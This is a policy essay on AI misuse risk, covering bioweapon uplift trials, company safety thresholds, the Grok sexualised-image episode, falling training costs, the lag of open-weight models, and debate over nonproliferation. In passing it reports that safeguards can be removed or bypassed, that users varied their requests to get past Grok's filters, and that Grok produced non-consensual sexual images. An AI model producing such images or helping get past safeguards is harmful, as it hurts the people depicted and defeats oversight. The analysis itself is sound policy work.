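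That figure may overstate the novices' laboratory skills, because people who can choose the right plan are probably more careful there too. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A shortage of good advice protects much less than a shortage of manual skill, because each new model can improve the advice for everyone at once.

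Safeguards may keep some of that advice from people who would misuse it. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9 per cent of the time, averaged across categories of harm. But Beam is an open-weight model, so a determined user can remove its safeguards.

The large trial cost $1.9 million, and the leading companies released four new models while it was running, according to METR (2026). METR is a group that tests AI models, and one of its researchers was a senior author of the trial. The group proposes running such trials about twice a year. Even at that pace, the results would usually be about models the companies had already replaced.

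### What the forecasters made of it

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The 17 virologists in the group were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, expected 8 and 16 per cent.

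The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they learned the results. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in novices' success rate would roughly double the forecasters' original estimate. Most of them evidently thought that a major outbreak depended on much more than novices' ability to do the laboratory work.

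### Novices and experts in company rules

AI companies have written the ability-and-motive argument into their safety policies. These policies set capability levels at which a company must strengthen its safeguards, and they distinguish between helping novices and helping experts.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. It set a higher one for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes that already had expert teams. OpenAI's 2025 framework also distinguished between helping novices and helping experts. A model reached the "High" level if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous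 one.

Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's trials with novices contributed to the decision, and that earlier studies of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial tested models of the same generation, and its pooled estimate makes a tripling unlikely for hands-on tasks. But Anthropic was measuring other parts of the process, such as planning, where models are stronger. It also had to decide before the trial finished, and stricter protections were a reasonable precaution given such uncertain evidence.

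Companies measure novices and experts separately because the same relative increase in the chance of success has very different effects in each group. If AI doubles a novice's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, that adds one success per thousand attempts, while doubling an expert's chance from 30 to 60 per cent adds three per ten. Experts are also better at noticing when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that how much AI helps may depend on how much the user already knows.

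Trials with experts are harder to run because, as METR points out, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in new research is harder to define than success in a known procedure. OpenAI has begun testing some expert-level abilities in the models themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test that used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to see whether a model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support.

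The limited public evidence on real attempts at misuse also involves trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had banned accounts over biological research that could have helped with weapons, and all five involved researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Such research also has peaceful uses, so the users may not have wanted to hurt anyone. Novices may be missing from the list because they aren't trying, or because they give up when a model refuses. A company that publishes only its most notable cases may also leave out clumsy attempts.

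Computer crime shows what can happen when an attack doesn't require a laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy who each used AI to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One of the criminals stole login data covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These people had a motive and used the ability once they had it, but the wish to kill millions of people is rare compared with motives such as greed and espionage.

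### The best objection, and Amodei's reply

Amodei answers several objections to his argument, including the claim that everything a novice needs is already on Google. He thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that AI may become capable of guiding someone through a biological attack without anyone wanting to carry one out.

Most lone attackers are disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict. A biological weapon may infect its user, is hard to aim at a chosen victim, and does not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. Making one would also take months, even with an AI explaining every step, and many disturbed people don't have that much patience.

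Amodei accepts that all this may be true but calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and some attackers have already used AI models in attacks that did not involve biology. Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of September 2001 were. He also fears that advances in biology might eventually make more selective attacks possible, which would attract people with other motives. Even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, it only has to lead to an attack once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years and across millions of users.

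The hijackers lacked a skill, so several of them took flying lessons. A group that patient could also send a member to study biology, so AI would save it time rather than give it an ability it could never have gained otherwise. Aum's patience and trained members were not enough, however, and good advice might have made a difference. A disturbed loner would need AI to make the work possible and short enough to finish before losing interest.

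The laboratory trial gives some idea of how much patience that takes. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but they earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and they worked in a laboratory that was already built and stocked. Even so, about 94 per cent did not complete the three core tasks. A better model would probably raise the success rate, but a lone attacker would also have to find the equipment, keep the work secret and continue for months without pay.

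## Harm from users who are not adversaries

Most people who do harm with a widely available technology don't need the rare motive or months of patience that a lone attacker needs to release a virus. Some make mistakes, some do something unkind because it takes ten seconds, and some do what everyone else is doing until the effects add up. Different measures work against each of these three kinds of harm.

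A driver glancing at a phone is an example of carelessness, and the exhaust from a whole city's traffic is an example of cumulative harm. Casual abuse happens when someone deliberately hurts another person but wouldn't have bothered if it had taken skill, money or effort. For example, a teenager asks a chatbot to undress a classmate in a photograph because a friend is watching.

Some people who make such pictures are adversaries who want to humiliate the person in them. Others are casual abusers who want a laugh and haven't thought about the victim. An outsider usually can't tell the two apart, but they respond differently to obstacles. A determined abuser will look for another tool, while a casual one will probably do something else.

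### Misuse, accident and structure

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington research group Center for a New American Security, that military planners paid too little attention to mistakes. Armed forces pursue better technology partly to deter their rivals, but "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Rivals soon copy the technology, and some spend less on safety. As the technology spreads, complicated systems also interact more, so the risk of accidents grows even if nobody attacks.

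Danzig did not think anyone could reliably estimate this risk or eliminate it. He wanted the military to shift some of its planning from malicious acts to unintended harm, design systems that recover well from failure, and help opponents keep control of their own systems. "Error is as important as malevolence," he said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), adding that the people who make these mistakes are often quite smart.

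Bostrom describes an American nuclear test in 1954 in which the physicists expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Members of the public have far weaker tools than nuclear physicists, but they also have much less training, and there are many more of them.

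Analysts often divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and added a third category, structure, which covers the incentives and circumstances that make a harmful step likely.

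One example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

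Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is a malicious person's motives or access. For an accident, it is how careful or competent the engineer is. If the cause is structural, replacing one person leaves the risk about the same, because the next person faces the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. The categories overlap, as in the Uber crash, so they are more useful for finding remedies than for classifying cases.

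Cumulative harm is the clearest structural case of harm from users who are not adversaries. Bostrom calls its extreme form a "Type-2b vulnerability", a level of technology at which a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. His example is a world where the same greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3. No driver in that world could cause the devastation alone, and none would need unusual values to contribute to it, because money, status and convenience would be incentive enough.

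When many people each contribute a little to a harm, halving their number roughly halves the damage. If a million people each do £10 of damage, persuading half of them to stop saves about £5 million. But halving the number of rare attackers may barely change the risk of catastrophe. Taxes, default settings and social disapproval change what most people do but miss a stubborn minority, so they are much more useful against cumulative harm than against rare attackers. They should also work against carelessness and casual abuse, if society can tolerate the cases that remain.

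### Consumer drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more than 800,000 drones on its register in 2025. The actual number of drones is higher, since hobbyists register once for all the drones they own and don't have to register those that weigh 250 grams or less. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. Many come from pilots who saw a small object for a second or two, and some of these objects were probably birds or balloons.

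Confirmed collisions show more clearly how incidents happen. In September 2017 a man in Brooklyn flew a camera drone about two and a half miles away, well out of sight, and it hit a US Army helicopter. He did not know about the temporary flight restrictions in the area, and he learned of the collision only when federal investigators contacted him, having traced him through a part of the drone that lodged in the helicopter. In January 2025 another man launched a drone from the top of a car park to look at the damage from the Los Angeles fires. He lost sight of it, and it knocked a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane, grounding the plane for several days.

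Neither man expected to hit anything. Both broke the rule against flying a drone out of sight. A rule can change what such people do if they know about it and expect someone to notice when they break it.

American hobbyists must pass a free online safety test, and most owners must register. Since 2023 nearly all registered drones must also use Remote ID, a signal that works rather like a number plate:

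1. The owner registers with the FAA and records the drone's serial number.
2. In flight, the drone broadcasts an identifying number, its position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot's controller, by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.
3. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to a name, which it can give to the police.
4. A police officer can walk over to the pilot, or find the owner later.

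An older drone can carry an add-on transmitter that broadcasts its take-off point instead of the controller's position. Britain brought in a similar requirement for many new drones in January 2026 and plans to extend it to most older ones in 2028. It also lowered the drone weight at which people must register or take a test from 250 grams to 100 grams.

A drone identification scheme such as Remote ID doesn't require anyone to guess what a pilot intends. Pilots who know that the police can find the controller have a reason to check the map before taking off, and police can easily find and correct those who still stray near a runway. The scheme depends on police using it, but the US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that the local forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID.

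Remote ID is much less useful against a deliberate attacker, who can build a drone without a transmitter or disable the one it has. In December 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick airport for long periods over three days and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. The police never found a culprit. If someone was flying there on purpose, they are unlikely to have broadcast their position. At best, Remote ID narrows the search, because a drone without a signal is more suspicious when most drones flown by honest users broadcast one. The police still need radar, cameras or radio detectors to notice it.

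Stopping a hostile drone requires other powers, which legislators have been slower to grant. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so someone who shoots one down or jams its controls may be committing a federal crime. In 2018 Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security in certain situations, as it had already done for the military at some sites. State and local police still had to ask for federal help. In December 2025, six months before the football World Cup, the SAFER SKIES Act extended the power to state and local police and prison services whose officers had completed federal training and used approved equipment.

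Those limits are sensible because the countermeasures are dangerous too. A disabled drone may fall on the crowd the police are trying to protect, and a jammer can interfere with other people's radios. Governments can therefore apply a light rule to every drone owner while allowing only a few trained officers to bring a drone down.

### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In December 2025 it became able to edit images. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

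Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (New York Times, 2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

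The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled this up to a total of 4.6 million:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

This figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately reports that 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

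The best minimum for sexualised images of women is probably 1.8 million, and the best estimate under a broader definition is probably 3 million. The researchers could not check consent, so neither figure is a count of abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted underwear and swimwear as sexual, so its total would include a bikini picture that a user requested of himself, as Musk did.

On 8 January X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images even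 when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measured the abuse that remained on X. The study collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. Software flagged 2,643 as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3 per cent of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The 3 per cent can't be compared with the 65 per cent found in January, because the study counted only cases in which a user had explicitly asked for intimate images.

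The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine people accounted for a fifth. There seem to be a large casual group and a small persistent one. The two are hard to separate because a random sample misses most of what any one person does, so some users who appeared once had probably made such requests before. The study also began after X had put image editing behind a paywall, which may have driven away many casual users.

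### Why a list of attackers would have missed it

If X's engineers had listed likely attackers in the autumn of 2025, they would probably have named blackmailers, stalkers and people who trade in child abuse images. They would then have estimated that Grok added very little to what each attacker could already do, because websites that "nudify" photographs had existed for years and anyone determined enough was already using them.

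Grok mainly reduced the effort of making and publishing nudified images. Fontana and colleagues point out that an abuser used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, one public reply did all four. People who would never have visited a nudification site could now join in something that looked like a game.

The timing supports this explanation. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and Grok's output over the next nine days was fourteen times that of the previous nine. The number of people with a settled wish to humiliate women is unlikely to have grown nearly that much over the new year. It would have been more useful to ask what an ordinary user would do with a free, instant image editor when other people were already using it to undress strangers.

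Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports that X had filed under the Act. In one of them, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk. X did not assess Grok in any of the three reports. Vergnolle argues that it should have, because Grok was either part of X's service or a related system.

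But this was also plain neglect. Vergnolle, citing internal documents, reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and thinks the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. Sexual deepfakes were a well-known form of misuse, so a competent team using the old method would have listed them. It would have been more likely to misjudge their scale than to overlook them.

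### Safety or security?

Many engineers would say that these are problems of product safety, not security. They would call a drone that strays near a runway, or a chatbot that generates fake nude images of strangers, an unsafe product. Regulators have dealt with unsafe products for decades without threat models or intelligence agencies, and their methods already account for misuse. For example, a toy maker has to assume that children will put the toy in their mouths, whatever the instructions say.

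This is largely right, and it has practical advantages. Security institutions tend to work in secret and to treat people as suspects, which would be a poor way to deal with 800,000 drones whose owners are mostly harmless. The label also affects who acts and what they have to prove:

| | Product safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A regulator | Police, prosecutors or the military |
| On what evidence | What the product lets ordinary users do, and whether the company assessed the risk | What a particular person did or planned |
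| Against whom | The company, or all users through a general rule | The individual attacker |
| Usual result | A redesign, a fine or a withdrawal from sale | An arrest, a seizure or a blocked attack |

Britain acted against both the company and its users over the Grok images. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later into whether the company had done enough to assess and reduce the risk. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime, and on 6 February it also became a crime to create or request them. Police can prosecute a persistent abuser under that law, but they couldn't investigate 1.8 million images one by one. X reduced the number within days by changing the product.

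Legal categories can also leave gaps. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate images on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, even though the victim and the picture might be the same. The privacy regulator opened a separate inquiry on 3 February into whether X and xAI had handled personal data lawfully. The European Commission had opened an investigation on 26 January, and Brazil and California were also investigating, according to OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026).

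These inquiries are slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, was still open after nine months. Ofcom had by then narrowed it to illegal content and made no finding against X. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

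The European Union has since legislated against the AI systems themselves. From 2 December 2026, companies may not offer systems that can produce such material unless they have adequate safeguards (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The fine is up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. For depictions of adults, the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of sexually explicit activity. Many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis, and some of those may not be covered.

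The product-safety view is weakest when users adapt. A child who chews a toy isn't trying to defeat the toy maker, but some Grok users kept changing their requests until one worked. Fontana and colleagues found that three-quarters of the abusive conversations combined at least two kinds of alteration, such as a new outfit and a different pose, and that many of the requests would look innocent on their own. A filter for the word "bikini" won't stop a user who keeps changing the request. Even if most of the people a filter stops are not adversaries, its designers need to think about adversaries to make it work well.

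Some suppliers adapt as well. X has a known owner, advertisers and revenue to lose, so a regulator can put pressure on it. The operators of nudification sites often have none of these. Nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the European ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A single day is too short to judge the law, but a fine has little effect on a company that nobody can find. The authorities will probably have to identify the operators of such sites, cut off their payments and block access, which is much closer to security work.

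## Why keeping a fixed capability scarce gets harder each year

X could cut the number of abusive images within days because it ran the software that made them. Nobody has that control once people have copies of a model on their own computers, so a government worried about a more dangerous capability may want to keep it scarce from the start. Governments have mostly managed this with fissile material, which is still expensive to make after eighty years. But the cost of training an AI model to a given standard falls quickly, so a government trying to keep an AI capability scarce has to control more people every year.

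### Two effects of falling costs

Compute is the processing power that goes into training a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what developers get for their money with a simple function:

p = f(i)

Here i is the amount a developer spends on compute, and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f improves over time because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test about every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of reaching a given performance roughly every six and a half months. Actual costs fell at about that rate. Training a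 program to reach 93 per cent accuracy on the test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

As AI training becomes more compute-efficient, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount as before also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

AI can spread widely while a few companies stay ahead, because an advance that lets a university train last year's best model also lets the largest companies train a better one. Those companies have also raised their spending faster than anyone else. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at large developers and reach others later.

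Leading developers lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a company that spends heavily on a new one can make it only slightly more accurate than one a student builds.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner uses the same pattern to separate two kinds of policy goal. Frontier targets concern the best systems at any given time, for example by limiting how many organisations can build them. Fixed-capability targets concern a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Toner argues that governments can pursue frontier targets by watching a few very large computing centres, because the best models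 keep getting more expensive to train. Fixed-capability targets, however, get harder to meet every year.

Preventing terrorists from misusing AI means keeping a fixed level of capability scarce, because a model that can guide someone through making smallpox does not become safer when a better model comes out. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

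Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. The delay may be even shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### A $100 million capability three years later

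Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, so reaching the same score takes about 6 times less compute each year.

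Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls sixfold each year. It will cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $460,000 after three:

$100 million ÷ 6³ = $100 million ÷ 216 ≈ $460,000

A company with $50 million to spend could reach the capability in about five months, and a research group with $500,000 could do so in about three years.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which give quite different values. Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over three years:

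| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range | $100 million |
| 4 times | Llama 2 models | $1.6 million |
| 6 times | Average of the three families | $460,000 |
| 20 times | Llama 3.1 models | $12,500 |
| 50 times | Top of the range | $800 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models, but did not have enough data to check this.

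The estimate counts computing operations, not dollars, so cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, the $460,000 would fall to about $160,000. But the estimate covers only the final training run, and a developer also has to pay staff, buy data and run experiments that fail. Smaller developers may also not know the leading companies' best methods, many of which are secret. And C measures general ability, so the cost of one dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

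Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a stronger model. Distillation can save a follower a great deal of money. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, has nearly the same capability score, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times as many. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but if it is anywhere near right, the computation needed to catch up fell much faster than sixfold a year. Distillation is one possible explanation.

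### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most people who want a capability will wait for someone else to train a model that has it and publish the weights, rather than train one themselves. Several groups have measured this wait by finding how long ago the best closed models, whose weights are private, first matched the performance of today's best open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a public index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

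Epoch AI repeated a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average lag was four months if an open-weight model counted as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better, and six months if the open-weight model had to score higher.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, was similar in overall capability to a closed model from December 2025. In cybersecurity, it was similar to one from February 2026.

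Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on two kinds of cyber task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and several longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer long attacks than short tasks.

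Epoch AI has a separate capability score for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the next version, scored 160 in October. The best closed models had scored 157 in March, 165 in April and 171 by October.

| Measured by | Abilities | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
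| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of three to seven months fits all these results, but it is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber ability through most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models have been catching up. But Epoch AI estimated an overall lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than its figure for 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the cyber gap had broadly held since July.

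The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and 93 days a month later.

The true gap may be somewhat larger than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Companies also keep some of their best closed models unreleased. AISI's results, however, may overstate the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

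Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

The public gets new capabilities much sooner than falling costs alone would allow. With training costs falling sixfold a year, a capability that cost $100 million to train still costs about $41 million six months later, far more than a terrorist group or a hobbyist could pay. The public gets it that soon because a few well-funded companies pay for the training and then give the weights away. If none of them did, a fixed capability might stay scarce for a few years, but probably not much longer.

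### The case for AI nonproliferation

Some people conclude that governments should stop dangerous AI from spreading, much as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Toner summarises their argument, which starts much as Amodei's does:

1. AI could at some point make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, and some people will try.
2. Society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions.
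3. The only way to manage the risk is therefore to keep such systems out of most people's hands.

Toner considers *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) an unusually clear statement of this view. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. As Toner describes it, they propose three measures:

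- Compute security means tracking where advanced chips are, so that malicious groups can't collect enough of them.
- Information security means guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft or release.
- Safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

The three measures cover the main ways of getting a dangerous capability: training a model, obtaining a copy, and using one through a company's service. A gap in any of them weakens the others. For example, safeguards on a company's service do little if people can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

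### Wider controls for a few months' delay

Toner thinks the premises are basically right but rejects the conclusion. She agrees that there are few options besides these three measures if the aim is to keep a fixed capability scarce indefinitely. But she thinks that is the wrong aim, because the controls would have to become steadily more invasive while working less and less well.

Limiting a capability by tracking chips gets harder as training requires fewer of them. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 advanced chips today. Only a few organisations own that many, so inspectors could visit them all. If the number needed fell by a factor of six each year, it would be about 460 after three years and 13 after five. By then the inspectors would have to watch universities, hospitals and small companies, nearly all of which would be doing something harmless.

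In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that enforcing nonproliferation would require legal restrictions on open-weight models and even on using capable models through a company's service. They think governments would need licensing systems that gave them lasting authority over what companies and researchers could publish. They ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers from moving between countries.

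Kapoor and Narayanan expect all this to produce a delay of a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, warning that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat such brittle controls at once, and that the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences.

The measured lag supports the estimate of what controls achieve now, but it is weaker evidence about what stricter controls could achieve. Governments have not yet seriously tried to stop companies from publishing weights, so the lag shows only how long a capability stays scarce when publication is legal. A ban enforced by all the main AI countries could probably add a year or more to the lag. Getting those countries to agree would be very hard, and the ban would still become less effective as training gets cheaper.

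### When a short delay is worth having

Restricting access to a capability for even a few months can give defenders useful time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own, and at first gave it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By September Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in making open release look reckless. The defenders still had about five months to find flaws before an open-weight model could do similar work.

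However, finding a flaw takes less time than getting everyone to install the fix. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures overstretched emergency response teams in October 2026. Openly available models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in that article replies that criminals can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

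A delay alone only postpones the danger. In the survival model's example with 0.18 expected collapses a year, a six-month delay avoids 0.09 expected collapses, but the yearly risk afterwards is the same as it would have been without one. That risk falls only if people use the time to improve their defences. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer and supports modest measures to lengthen it, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while.

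Stronger controls are easier to justify where defences are poor. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a large advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology, even when defenders have superior models. They want governments to watch for such capabilities and prepare ways of restricting them in advance. For a harm that nobody can defend against, even an intrusive policy might be justified if it delayed the capability's spread by two years. But the capability would be no easier to keep scarce, so supporters of the policy would still need a plan for when the delay ended.

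Some of the same controls make sense for other purposes. Toner thinks restricting chip exports is useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build computing centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. She sees some promise in features built into chips that could help the United States and China check that each is keeping an agreement on advanced AI. She is also much less confident that society can adapt to AI systems that escape human control, a danger that comes from the most advanced systems.

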